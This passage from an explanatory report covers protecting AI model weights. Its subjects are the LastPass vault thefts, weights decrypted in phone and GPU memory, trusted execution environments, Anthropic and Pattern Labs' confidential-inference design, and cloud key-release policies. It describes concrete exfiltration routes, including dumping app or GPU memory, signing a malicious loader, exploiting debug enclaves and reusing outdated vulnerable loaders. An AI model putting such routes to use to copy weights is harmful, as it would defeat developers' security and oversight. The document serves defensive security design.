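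The attacker also took a backup of a separate database that LastPass used for its second login step and for business customers' logins. LastPass had encrypted this database and stored the key elsewhere, but Toubba said the key was among the secrets stolen in the same intrusion. In January 2023, LastPass's parent company, GoTo, disclosed that an attacker had taken encrypted backups and an encryption key from storage the two companies shared, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Keeping a key in a different place from the data gives little protection if one stolen login gives access to both.

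### Vaults opened years later

In December 2022, LastPass told customers that guessing a master password that followed its default settings would take "millions of years" with generally available technology. It also warned that weaker passwords would need far fewer attempts. The attacker had the vaults on their own machines, so they could keep guessing indefinitely without being locked out.

TRM Labs' *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach*, which The Hacker News (2025) reported in December, concluded that attackers had opened stolen vaults protected by weak master passwords and emptied cryptocurrency wallets whose private keys were stored inside. Anyone with such a key can spend the wallet's money. The report put the number of stolen vaults at roughly 30 million. TRM, a company that traces cryptocurrency, followed more than $35 million in stolen funds, of which about $28 million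 was laundered in late 2024 and early 2025 and about $7 million came from a wave of thefts it identified in September 2025.

The ICO had taken a more reassuring view weeks earlier, in a notice dated 20 November 2025. It said it had seen no evidence that anyone had read vault data in unencrypted form. It rated the infringements as low in seriousness, citing a lack of evidence of material harm to customers, and left the encrypted vaults out of that assessment.

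Both findings can be true. The ICO was investigating harm to LastPass's individual UK customers and relied heavily on what the company told it, while TRM looked at wallets worldwide. TRM's evidence is also indirect. TRM explains how it followed the money in much more detail than how it established that the wallet keys came from LastPass vaults, and it sells the kind of tracing it describes. Even so, one would expect thefts on this scale if criminals had millions of vaults, some with weak passwords, and the ICO's lack of evidence in Britain is weak grounds for thinking that none has been opened.

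A new master password protects the vault on LastPass's servers, but the attacker's copy still opens with the old one. Customers' only real remedy was to make the stolen contents useless by changing every stored password and moving any cryptocurrency to a new wallet.

### Passwords compared with random keys

Unlike the key to encrypted weights, the key to a LastPass vault can be calculated by anyone who guesses the master password. At the time of the breach, LastPass ran each master password through 100,100 rounds of a hash function by default to slow down guessing. If an attacker could still test 100,000 passwords a second, trying a list of a billion common passwords would take less than three hours per vault. LastPass has since raised the default to 600,000 rounds, which would increase that time to about 17 hours, but the change does not affect copies that were already stolen.

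A randomly generated 256-bit data key has no likely values to try first, so the LastPass thefts are not evidence that an attacker could guess the key to an encrypted weight file. Guessing would be a danger if an employee protected a copy of the key with a password, as LastPass's engineers did when they kept their keys in their password vaults.

The remaining danger is that the key leaks later. Weights are more exposed to this than the vaults were, because one data key usually decrypts an entire weight file. Each vault had its own key, so opening one did not help an attacker open another. The damage may lessen with time, since an old model is probably worth less to a competitor once better ones exist, but a thief who wants it for a harmful purpose may not need the newest model.

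Suppose the invented company encrypts its weights before upload, and an intruder uses the login of one of the 374 people with only the storage read right to copy the weight file and its encrypted data key. The intruder then needs only one person who can get the data key decrypted. That could be any of the 25 people with the decrypt right, the 6 who can edit the key policy or the 4 organisation administrators. This makes 35 people, compared with 30 under rule 3 before the theft. The additional 5 work only on the key service and could not fetch the file, which the intruder now has.

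Unlike LastPass's customers, the company could make the stolen copy useless. It would encrypt its weights under a new data key and a new wrapping key, check that the new files work, and then destroy the old wrapping key. None of the 35 could then help the intruder unless they had saved the old data key. But the company would first have to know about the theft. Thompson copied Capital One's data in March 2019, and the bank's logs recorded her commands, but the bank didn't learn of the breach until July, when a stranger emailed it.

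## Models decrypted in memory on phones and GPU servers

Re-encryption can make a stolen file useless, but it does not protect the plaintext weights in the memory of a machine running the model.

### Why inference needs plaintext weights

Running a trained model on new input is called inference, and it consists mostly of multiplication. At each layer, the program multiplies a table of weights, W, by a list of numbers, x, from the previous layer to get y = Wx. If a weight is 3 and the input is 2, the product is 6. AES encryption doesn't preserve arithmetic, so doubling the encrypted form of 3 gives a number that decrypts to a meaningless value.

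Homomorphic encryption, unlike ordinary encryption, preserves arithmetic. A server can add and multiply the ciphertexts to get an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. In principle, the server could run a model without holding the plaintext weights.

Researchers who apply homomorphic encryption to language models usually encrypt the user's prompt and leave the weights readable, as *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (2025) describes. Even this is very slow. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that processing an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens took 366.4 seconds on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, with all 8 billion of the model's parameters held in plaintext on the server. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) reports 544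 seconds to generate a single token with GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with about 124 million parameters.

For comparison, *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports about 116 tokens per second from an 8-billion-parameter model running normally. That model is more than 60 times the size of GPT-2 small, and at that speed it would produce about 63,000 tokens in 544 seconds. The hardware differed, but that explains very little of the gap.

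Encrypting the weights as well as the prompt would take more computation. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) treats encrypted weights and encrypted prompts as separate options and notes that the choice affects speed. Even if the prompt is in plaintext, multiplying it by encrypted weights gives an encrypted result, so the server has to multiply one ciphertext by another from the second layer onward. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) identifies that operation as especially computationally intensive.

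The methods are improving quickly. Fan and colleagues' method ran about 4.5 times faster than an earlier design on the same hardware, and Kanpak and Unat's took 4,715 seconds per token before they optimised it. But even if the methods became another hundred times faster, GPT-2 small would still need more than five seconds per token. Someone would also have to hold the key that decrypts the model's answers, and in the simplest arrangement the same key decrypts the weights.

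### From the encrypted file to GPU memory

Large models run on GPUs, processors that do many multiplications at once and have their own memory. On an ordinary server, a weight file that the developer encrypted before upload passes through four places:

| Place | Form of the weights | How long they stay there |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Ciphertext | Until someone deletes the file |
| The server's main memory | Ciphertext, then plaintext | During loading, or longer if the program keeps a copy |
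| The link between the CPU and the GPU | Plaintext | During the transfer |
| GPU memory | Plaintext | As long as the model is running |

The server's main memory can hold several copies of the weights at once. When Zhu and colleagues loaded an encrypted block of weights of about 300 megabytes, memory use peaked at nearly 900 megabytes. The program held the encrypted block, a decrypted copy and a second decrypted copy for the software that runs the model.

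The data key also passes through main memory, unless S3 decrypts the file before sending it. The weights end up in GPU memory either way.

Decrypted weights stay in GPU memory much longer than anywhere else outside storage. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a server copies the weights to the GPU when the service starts, and the GPU then reads them for every token it generates. The same unchanged copy may serve millions of requests. Encrypting GPU memory would slow down every read, so even GPUs with security features for confidential work leave the weights there in plaintext and restrict who can read them.

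### Encrypted models in phone apps

App developers faced this problem early because running a model on a phone puts its weights on a device the customer controls. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone for tasks such as recognising faces and reading bank cards. Of these, 602 (41 percent) stored their models without encryption, so anyone who downloaded one of those apps had usable weights.

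The researchers then looked for decrypted models in the memory of 82 apps that seemed to encrypt them. They got the model to run in 29 of the apps and recovered it from 18 of those 29, or 62 percent, although the paper prints 66. Many apps used the same models, bought from the same suppliers, so the 18 recoveries affected 347 apps.

Most of the recovered models were still in memory in plaintext when the app was about to free the space. Extra encryption didn't protect the models in one lending app, which encrypted them individually and then again as a bundle, because the app had to remove both layers before it could use them.

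The 62 percent is not a reliable estimate for all apps with encrypted models. The sample favoured popular models, and Sun and colleagues could not get most of the apps to run their models, in some cases because the app required a local bank account. The 11 failures also do not show that those apps had better protection, because the researchers deliberately kept their tool simple and attributed the failures to its limitations.

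Under rule 3, everyone who can inspect the memory of their own phone has access to such a model. Of the 15 apps the paper describes individually, eight had at least 10 million downloads. Even if the developer gave the decryption key to only a few employees, millions of people might be able to obtain the weights.

Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies, and five replied. One of the five said it was waiting for hardware that could encrypt models securely. Phones already had TEEs, but a program inside one could not easily use the phone's GPU, and more than half of the apps with on-device models relied on GPUs for speed.

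### Running the model in a phone's secure area

The models on phones have grown since then. The ones that Sun and colleagues described individually were 20 megabytes or smaller, while a language model with 8 billion parameters is about 8 gigabytes even when compressed. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, built a system that decrypts and runs models of this size inside a TEE.

They used Arm TrustZone, a hardware feature of many phones that separates a normal side, with the usual operating system and apps, from a secure side whose memory the normal side cannot read. Permanently reserving 8 gigabytes for the secure side would leave too little for everything else on a phone with 24 gigabytes at most. Loading the model only when someone asks a question avoids this, but a simple version of that approach added 11.6 seconds before the first word. TZ-LLM shortens the wait by overlapping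 the steps:

1. The normal operating system sets aside a block of memory and reads encrypted weights into it from the phone's storage.
2. TrustZone closes that block to the normal side.
3. The secure side decrypts the weights inside the block.
4. The model starts computing with its first layers while the later ones are still loading.
5. After the answer, the secure side erases weights and returns memory as the phone needs it, starting with the last layers.

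The file's key is also in the phone's storage, encrypted under a second key that the hardware protects. Only the secure side's operating system can use that second key, and it gives the decrypted file key only to the program that runs the model. This is envelope encryption again, with the phone's hardware acting as the key service.

The secure side also needs the phone's AI accelerator to reach an acceptable speed. Moving the accelerator's entire driver there would have added an estimated 60,000 lines of code, any of which might contain a security flaw. Wang and colleagues moved about 1,000 lines, enough to start a job and protect its data, and left scheduling and power management on the normal side.

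They measured the cost on a development board with 16 gigabytes of memory:

| Compared with an unprotected model that is | Delay before the first token | Speed after that |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded from storage for each request | 5.2 to 28.3 percent longer | 1.3 to 4.9 percent slower |
| Already in memory | 8.1 to 21.2 percent longer in two tests; 2.5 to 3.7 times the delay in a test with shorter prompts | 1.3 to 4.9 percent slower |

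The first comparison is a fairer test of the design, because few phones have enough free memory to keep a model loaded all day. Users who ask short questions would still notice the delay in the second comparison. Keeping some layers decrypted between requests reduces that delay but leaves plaintext in the secure memory for longer.

With this design, a phone's owner no longer counts under rule 3 if TrustZone works as intended. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks, because TrustZone does not encrypt the memory chips, and assume that the secure side's operating system is trustworthy. Anyone who can replace that system with their own version could read the weights, so the software's maker may still count.

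### Reading GPU memory from outside the server

Servers are better protected than phones because the developer usually decides who can log in to them. But many developers rent their servers in someone else's data centre. Jain and colleagues consider an attacker who has no login to the server running the model but can reach the hardware in one of three ways:

- through another computer in the same data centre
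- through another customer's GPU on the same high-speed connection
- by physically attaching equipment to the machine

An attacker who copies a model from memory gets raw bytes without the records showing which bytes belong to which layer. This hardly matters on an ordinary server, because the usual software stores weights in long, unbroken stretches and loads the layers in order. The attacker can work out most of the arrangement from the data itself.

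Jain and colleagues tested this by copying GPU memory with a previously published technique and trying to rebuild the model. They assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture and had at least one correct input-output pair for checking the result. They could reconstruct up to 11 gigabytes of weights within about eight hours.

Their defence, CloakLM, leaves the weights in plaintext but makes a copy of them harder to reassemble. It loads the layers in random order and scatters them across GPU memory in small pieces. In the two models for which the researchers report this figure, the share of the weights' address ranges in unbroken stretches of memory fell from over 90 percent to under 3 percent. CloakLM also fills the spare capacity of the link to the GPU with meaningless traffic, which raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

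With the pieces scattered, the same reconstruction method did not recover even 64 megabytes of weights within the eight hours. CloakLM did not measurably slow the running model, but the extra traffic lengthened start-up by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte.

The memory pieces are 2 megabytes each, so 64 megabytes makes 32 of them, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10^35 ways. That is too many to try, but a better method might find patterns that show which pieces belong together. The attacker could also keep the copy and work on it for years, as the LastPass thieves could with the vaults they stole, so failure within eight hours is weak evidence that a determined thief would fail. Jain and colleagues describe their aim as increasing the effort an attack takes, not keeping the weights secret.

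The evidence on eavesdropping is weaker. The researchers recorded transfers between the CPU and the GPU in software and simulated what an eavesdropper would have seen, rather than attaching equipment to the link. They used a small image-type network that sorts inputs into two classes. Shuffling the layers reduced the reconstructed copy's accuracy from about 0.9 to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. However, the network was far smaller than the models developers most want to protect.

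CloakLM also does not protect against the server's own administrators, who can look up where the software put each piece. Its security depends on the operating system and everyone who controls it being trustworthy. The main way to exclude administrators is to run the model in a TEE, for which Jain and colleagues cite a typical increase in delay of 10 to 20 percent.

### An encrypted file format and its limits

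Developers who send models to customers or partners often use Safetensors, a common file format with no built-in encryption. Zhu and colleagues designed CryptoTensors to add encryption to the format. Each tensor, or table of weights, gets its own data key, and a master key encrypts the data keys. The file's header remains readable, so existing software can still find the tensors, and a digital signature reveals any tampering. The header also contains rules on who may load the model. A separate key service checks these rules before it releases the master key.

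The format adds only about 0.25 kilobytes per tensor, but loading takes much longer. These are the times with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models:

| Model (billions of parameters) | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 s | 2.1 s | 6 |
| 1.7 | 0.5 s | 5.7 s | 10 |
| 4 | 1.1 s | 11.9 s | 11 |
| 8 | 1.7 s | 27.1 s | 16 |
| 14 | 3.1 s | 61.9 s | 20 |
| 32 | 7.6 s | 111.9 s | 15 |

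The paper's text gives an average slowdown of about eight times, but its measurements average about 13 times. Most of the delay comes from how the prototype copies data. For one tensor of about 300 megabytes, decryption took 13.5 percent of the loading time, and nearly all the rest was spent copying the data and converting it for use in Python. A better implementation could probably load encrypted models much faster.

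Once the model has loaded, it generates tokens within about 3 percent of its normal speed because the weights it uses are already decrypted. The library decrypts each tensor the first time a program requests it and keeps the plaintext in main memory for reuse. The accelerator also holds plaintext. Zhu and colleagues claim protection only against someone who has the file but not the keys.

Within that limit, they say a developer could safely put the encrypted file on a public website. Rule 1 would then count everyone who downloaded it, which could be thousands of people who can't read the weights. The people who could read them are those who can get the master key or read the memory of a machine that has loaded the model. Unlike an AWS wrapping key, which stays in its hardware, the master key goes to the machine that loads the file, and someone who saves it there can decrypt every other copy.

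### Server administrators at the invented company

At the invented company, 40 people administer the servers that run the model, and all of them can read the servers' memory. Ten of them are among the 20 employees who already have permission both to read the stored file and to decrypt it. The other 30 have no rights over the file or the key and were not included in the earlier count.

| Group | People | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
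|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the earlier count | 409 | 400 | 20 | 30 |
| Server administrators with no rights over the file or key | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 439 | 400 | 20 | 60 |

The number of people with access under rule 3 doubles, while the other two totals stay the same. An auditor who checked only the storage and key permissions would miss all 30 newcomers, and would need the list of people with administrator logins on the inference servers to find them.

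Stricter key management does not remove them either. Requiring second approvals for the policy editors and organisation administrators would lower the rule 3 total only from 60 to 50. Getting back to 20 would mean taking memory access away from the 30 people, either by giving fewer people administrator logins or by running the model where administrators cannot read it.

A server administrator could also work with one of the 374 people who have only the storage read right. If that colleague already had a copy of the encrypted file outside the company, the administrator would need to take only the data key from the server's memory, not the weights.

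## Anthropic and Pattern Labs' design for confidential inference

A company can stop its server administrators from reading plaintext weights by giving the data key to a program instead of to people. In their 2025 design paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a system in which the key service releases the key only to an approved loader inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The loader decrypts the weights there, so no employee needs permission to decrypt them.

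The paper sets out principles for building such a system, which is how Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) presented it. In an accompanying post, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), Anthropic called its research "just a sketch" and said it was too soon to forecast specific designs. Anthropic was still building its own version in June 2025, so the paper is not evidence of how Anthropic protects Claude's weights today.

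### The loader and the server around it

The design assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the servers, the network and the storage buckets that hold the encrypted weights. The attacker may be an outsider or an employee. The companies involved do not have to trust each other either, so the model's owner assumes that the cloud provider might try to steal the weights.

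Even the core of the server's operating system cannot read the TEE's memory, and debugging tools do not work inside the TEE. The loader has no direct network connection. Ordinary programs on the same server start the loader, fetch the encrypted weights and relay the loader's messages through a single channel.

The loader's program file is unencrypted, and anyone who obtains it can reverse-engineer it, so it must not contain any secrets. The loader gets the key and the weights only after it starts, so a developer can also use the same loader for many models.

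The developer has to encrypt the weights before uploading them, because with server-side encryption S3 would produce plaintext outside the TEE.

### How the key reaches the loader

The exchange uses a key pair. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. As before, W is the plaintext weights, C is the encrypted file, d is the data key, k is the wrapping key and E is the encrypted data key. The loader has public key p, private key s and measurement m, and the hardware has signing key h.

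1. The server starts the loader in a TEE, and the hardware computes m, a hash of the loader's code.
2. The loader generates a new key pair and keeps s in the TEE's memory.
3. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the measurement and the public key: A = Sign(h, m, p).
4. The loader sends A and E to the key service over an encrypted connection.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares m with its key-release policy. It refuses the request if either check fails.
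6. The key service computes d = Decrypt(k, E) and returns R = Encrypt(p, d).
7. The loader computes d = Decrypt(s, R) and then W = Decrypt(d, C).

A server administrator could copy A, E and R as they pass through the machine and still not learn the data key. The public key must be inside the signed attestation. Otherwise, an administrator could replace it with their own, and the key service would encrypt the data key for them. The loader makes a new key pair every time it starts, so a recorded copy of R is useless once that loader has shut down.

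The data key reaches only the loader's memory, so no employee has a chance to save it. AWS's key service supports this exchange. When a decryption request includes a signed attestation, the service encrypts its response under the public key in the attestation. Azure does something similar with the TEE's RSA public key, according to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar*.

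Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the key service checks the signature incorrectly, an attacker could replace the loader with a malicious one and still receive the key. An attacker who forged the hardware's signature could do the same.

### Attestation conditions in cloud key policies

On AWS, a developer can run the loader in a Nitro Enclave, an isolated environment attached to an ordinary cloud server. AWS's *Amazon KMS condition keys for Amazon Nitro Enclaves* gives a short key policy for this purpose. The table goes through it line by line, with the longer values shortened.

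| Line in the policy | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `"Sid": "Enable enclave data processing"` | A label for human readers, with no effect on permissions |
| `"Effect": "Allow"` | The statement grants a permission |
| `"Principal": … role/data-processing` | The permission goes to a role called data-processing, which the server uses |
| `"Action": "kms:Decrypt", …` | The role may decrypt data keys and perform four other operations |
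| `"Resource": "*"` | The statement applies to the key that has this policy |
| `"Condition": "StringEqualsIgnoreCase"` | The permission applies only if the next value matches, ignoring capital letters |
| `"kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384": "9fedcba8…"` | The hash of the enclave's program in the attestation must equal this one |

Under this statement, KMS denies any request that lacks a valid attestation from an enclave, but the statement does not cancel other permissions. If a developer leaves AWS's default key policy statement in place, an administrator can still use IAM to decrypt without an enclave. AWS suggests rewriting the default statement to exclude decryption, though anyone who can edit the policy can undo the change.

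A policy can check more than the program. AWS lists six measurements for an enclave. Three cover its code, one identifies the server's role, one identifies the individual server, and one covers the certificate that signed the program. A longer AWS example requires all six to match, which ties the key to one server. A developer with hundreds of servers would have to list each one and edit the policy after every replacement.

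For counting who has access, the most important choice is whether the policy names an exact program or accepts anything from an approved signer. All three clouds offer both:

| Service | One exact program | Any program from an approved signer |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | `PCR0` or `ImageSha384` | `PCR8` |
| Azure with Intel SGX, a TEE for single programs | `mrenclave` | `mrsigner` |
| Google Confidential Space, which runs packaged programs in a TEE | `image_digest` | `image_signatures` |

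Google also lets a policy require that the program come from a particular storage location. The example location in Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* ends in "latest", a label that normally moves to the newest upload. If a developer used only this condition, anyone who could upload a program to that location could replace the loader.

Some policies don't check the program. One example in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* requires only genuine AMD hardware and a virtual machine that meets Azure's rules for confidential ones. This helps keep out the cloud's operators, but an employee who controls the virtual machine could use it to run a program that copies the weights.

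The developer also depends on whoever verifies the hardware's evidence. On Azure, a separate attestation service verifies it and issues a token. Microsoft explains that the release policy specifies which service's tokens are accepted, so the people who run that service are part of the key-release authority.

On Google Cloud, the conditions may be set in a separate resource from the wrapping key, where an auditor might not think to look. In a tutorial for Confidential Space, Google puts them in a workload identity pool provider, which controls which outside identities Google Cloud accepts. A person who can edit this provider may be able to approve a different loader without permission to edit the key's own policy.

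A missing check can also open the TEE to the server's administrators. NCC Group (2025), a security company, reviewed how programs running in Confidential Space gain access to data on AWS. It found that if a customer omitted one check, a debug version of the environment could get access too. Google had documented the check, but NCC Group thought some readers might not realise how important it was. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can monitor a TEE running in debug mode, which defeats the TEE's purpose.

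### Extending the TEE to the GPU

A TEE on the CPU does not automatically cover the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include it.

The better option is native support, in which the GPU has its own trusted execution environment (TEE). The GPU receives encrypted data, decrypts it in private memory, turns off its debugging features and produces its own attestation. The key service can release the data key straight to the GPU, so the CPU handles only ciphertext. Otherwise, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU, and the developer has to trust both TEEs.

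For GPUs without these features, the CPU's TEE can take exclusive control of the GPU, which the paper calls bridging. Either the hardware blocks every other program from using the GPU, or the whole virtual machine becomes the TEE. The weights cross to the GPU unencrypted, and the paper calls this approach "not airtight". Using the whole virtual machine also brings an operating system and its services into the TEE, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights.

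Anthropic was working on an approach close to bridging because not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing. The design put a small loader in a separate virtual machine and left most of the inference software outside it, where engineers could change the software often without affecting security. The loader accepted only programs signed by an automated build server. The signature was meant to ensure that several engineers had reviewed the program.

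Anthropic acknowledged a gap in this version. The technology for sharing encrypted memory between a server and an accelerator was not yet well established, so for now the company would rely on its cloud providers to secure their buildings and their hypervisors, the software that separates virtual machines. A provider's employee with enough control over a hypervisor might still be able to read the weights, and would then count under rule 3.

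GPUs with native support also differ in what they protect. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) notes that NVIDIA's H100 does not encrypt its own memory or protect NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. The newer Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts its memory. Chrapek and colleagues say it does, while Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say that the GPU blocks outside access but leaves the contents in plaintext. A server administrator should be unable to read the memory in either case, but the difference matters if someone can attach equipment to the memory chips.

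Yin and Wang also found that customers who use several connected Blackwell GPUs cannot verify the software that sets up the connections. The machine's operator runs that software, so the customer has to trust the operator with it.

### Where to keep the key service

The paper compares three locations for the key service. The most convenient is the cloud provider's own service, in the model owner's account, because it may already be able to check the provider's attestations. Its drawbacks are the two already described: policy edits by an intruder and the provider's own access.

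The owner can instead build a key service and run it on its own machine, perhaps in a different cloud, where someone with a stolen login to the first account can't reach it. But the owner then has to protect the keys, secure a connection over an outside network and write code that checks attestations correctly. A small developer might make a mistake that a large cloud provider would have caught, and one mistake in the checking code could release the key to a malicious loader.

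The third location is the TEE itself, where the key service runs beside the loader. The TEE generates the encryption key and never releases it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this option.

It is also hard to build, because some TEEs have no permanent storage. The key would then exist only in the memory of a TEE that never shuts down. If that TEE failed, the developer could no longer decrypt the file unless it had another copy of the key, and that copy would need protection too.

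With any of these locations, someone still has to decide which loaders may have the key. On the owner's machine, that person is whoever administers the key service. Inside a TEE, the rules are part of the program, so control passes to the people who decide which new version can take over the key from the old one.

The paper proposes keeping the key service offline between loads, which limits when anyone can misuse it. If a developer connected the service for ten minutes a day, an intruder with a stolen decrypt permission could use the permission for less than 1 percent of the day.

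The owner can make the connection manually or automatically. If an employee has to do it, a server that crashes at night may stay down until that person wakes up. An automatic connection avoids this delay, but it also lets an intruder who can trigger a model load bring the key service online.

### Who controls the approved loader

Attestation proves which program is running but not that it is safe. Someone who controls the approved loader could add a few lines of code that send the decrypted weights out through the channel to the server. The hardware would measure the modified loader accurately, and if the policy accepted that measurement, the key service would release the key.

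Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that everyone whose data the loader handles should be able to inspect its source code. The model's owner and the cloud provider could own the code jointly, or they could publish it so that users can inspect it too.

Servers run a compiled version of the source code, so inspecting the source is not enough. An intruder on the build server, or an employee who runs it, could add code after the review. The paper's main solution is a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same file. One company builds the loader and publishes it, and the others build it themselves and compare the results. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the final packaging for the TEE.

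A matching file shows that nobody changed the program after the review, but the reviewers may still have missed something harmful in the source. If a reproducible build is not possible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source. The companies can also use a loader that an outside organisation has built and checked, but they then have to trust that organisation.

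Loaders also contain code from elsewhere, such as programming libraries, and any of it could leak the weights. The paper recommends starting with an empty package and adding only what the loader needs. The tools that build the loader need checking too. The paper cites a 2016 conference talk about build tools for Intel's SGX that were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker could have inserted malicious code.

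A faulty loader remains dangerous after it is replaced if the key policy still accepts it. An attacker can start the old version, exploit the flaw and read the weights. The paper calls this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. If the policy lists exact measurements, the developer can delete the old loader's measurement. If the policy accepts anything from a given signer, the old loader's signature is still valid, so the developer also needs to require a minimum version number. One of Microsoft's examples for SGX includes such a rule.

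### Ten or fifteen people at the invented company

Suppose the invented company adopts this design for the copy of the weights it uses for inference. It keeps the wrapping key in AWS KMS, lets only an attested loader decrypt, and uses GPUs whose memory the TEE covers.

The 20 employees who could fetch and decrypt the file lose permission to decrypt it, and the 40 server administrators can no longer read the weights in memory. Ten people belong to both groups, so this removes 50 of the 60 people under rule 3. The remaining 10 are the 6 policy editors and the 4 organisation administrators, any of whom could delete the attestation condition or approve a loader that leaks the weights.

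The company also sets up a release team of 5 other people who build and sign the loader. Its servers deploy the team's signed builds automatically. Whether these 5 have access depends on one line of the key policy:

| Group | Before the change | Policy accepts the team's signature | Policy names one exact measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage read right and decrypt right | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Server administrators with no rights over the file or key | 30 | 0 | 0 |
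| Storage read right and policy-edit right | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Organisation administrators | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Release team | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total under rule 3 | 60 | 15 | 10 |

If the policy accepts the signature, any member of the release team can sign a loader that leaks the weights. The servers will start the loader, which will fetch and decrypt the file with its own permissions. The team member doesn't need permission to access the storage or the key.

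If the policy specifies one exact measurement, KMS refuses the altered loader until one of the 10 people approves its measurement. A team member could try to deceive one of them, but could not get the loader accepted alone. With a reproducible build, the approver could first check that the measurement matches the reviewed source code.

If the policy names an exact measurement, someone has to change the policy for every new version of the loader, including urgent repairs. This should be manageable because the loader is small and generic, and according to the paper, a well-designed one should need few changes. If the company also required a second person to approve every policy change, with no way to bypass the requirement, no one person could read this copy of the weights, though two people working together still could.

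Rule 1 still gives 400, because the same people can download the encrypted file. Rule 2 falls from 20 to 0, because no employee has permission to decrypt the weights. The company could truthfully say this, even though 15 employees could obtain the plaintext.

These totals also depend on the policy rejecting debug versions. If the policy accepted one, the 40 server administrators could start it and read its memory. The total with an exact measurement would then rise from 10 to 50.

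### Plaintext copies outside the design

The totals of 10 and 15 apply only to one copy of the weights, and the paper says that insecure backups could defeat the protection. The paper covers inference rather than training, which is a bigger gap because a model trained on ordinary servers exists in plaintext before anyone encrypts it for the loader.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest two ways to protect the plaintext weights that training produces. A developer can secure its training servers as well as possible and destroy the plaintext once it has encrypted the weights. Or it can train the model inside a TEE and encrypt the weights there, so that even its own staff never have direct access to them. Destroying the plaintext is easier, but the developer has to find every copy, including any that researchers have moved to other machines.

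When the invented company moves to the new design, it also needs to encrypt the weights under a new data key and delete the old files, because any of the 20 people who used to decrypt the weights may have saved the old key.

### The cost in speed

In published tests from 2025 and 2026, confidential computing reduced a model's throughput, the number of tokens it generates per second, by about 1 to 39 percent. Most of the testers have a commercial interest in the results. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid, who published *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* in 2026, work for Confidential.ai, which also sells it. NVIDIA published results for its own GPUs in 2026. Chrapek and colleagues are at ETH Zurich, a university, but had support from Intel, whose TEEs they also tested.

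| Tested by | Hardware | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 NVL | Llama 2 7B | 4 to 8 percent |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | 13 percent |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Gemma-4-26B | 28 percent |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34 to 39 percent |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5 percent |
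| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3 percent |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server, modified software | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0 to 7.5 percent |

The B200 and B300 are Blackwell GPUs. Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU itself. Yin and Wang found that a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. The delay comes from the link between the CPU and the GPU, where data must be encrypted. Sustained transfers to the GPU fell from about 55 to 11 gigabytes per second, and each small transfer took extra time to set up.

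Ordinary inference software makes many small transfers and tries to overlap them with other work. The encrypted link largely prevents this, so settings that normally save time can make the model slower. In another test of Qwen3.6-27B, Yin and Wang turned off one such setting:

| Setting | Unprotected | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap on (the default) | 4,522 tokens per second | 3,550 tokens per second |
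| Overlap off | 4,153 tokens per second | 4,104 tokens per second |

With the overlap off, the confidential server was only about 1 percent slower than an unprotected one. But a developer without confidential computing would leave the overlap on, so the fairer comparison is between 4,104 and 4,522, a loss of about 9 percent.

The low figures from Asad and Grunseid also depend on the length of the model's answers. Their results for MiniMax-M2.7 are for answers of 2,048 tokens. In a separate series of single runs on eight GPUs, the loss was about 1 percent at that length and 14 percent for answers of 256 tokens. A service that mostly gives short answers should expect a larger loss than the headline figure.

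Starting the model can take much longer because all the weights must cross the encrypted link. Using standard software on a B300, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by preparing several encrypted channels in advance and using them in parallel. Most of their B300 figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little, but a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

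Training inside a TEE would avoid leaving plaintext copies behind, but a TEE slows training more than it slows inference. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that each training step took 11 to 13 percent longer for two models, and 24 percent longer when they trained one of them with less precise numbers. If cost rose in proportion to time, a 13 percent increase would add about $10 million to the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4.

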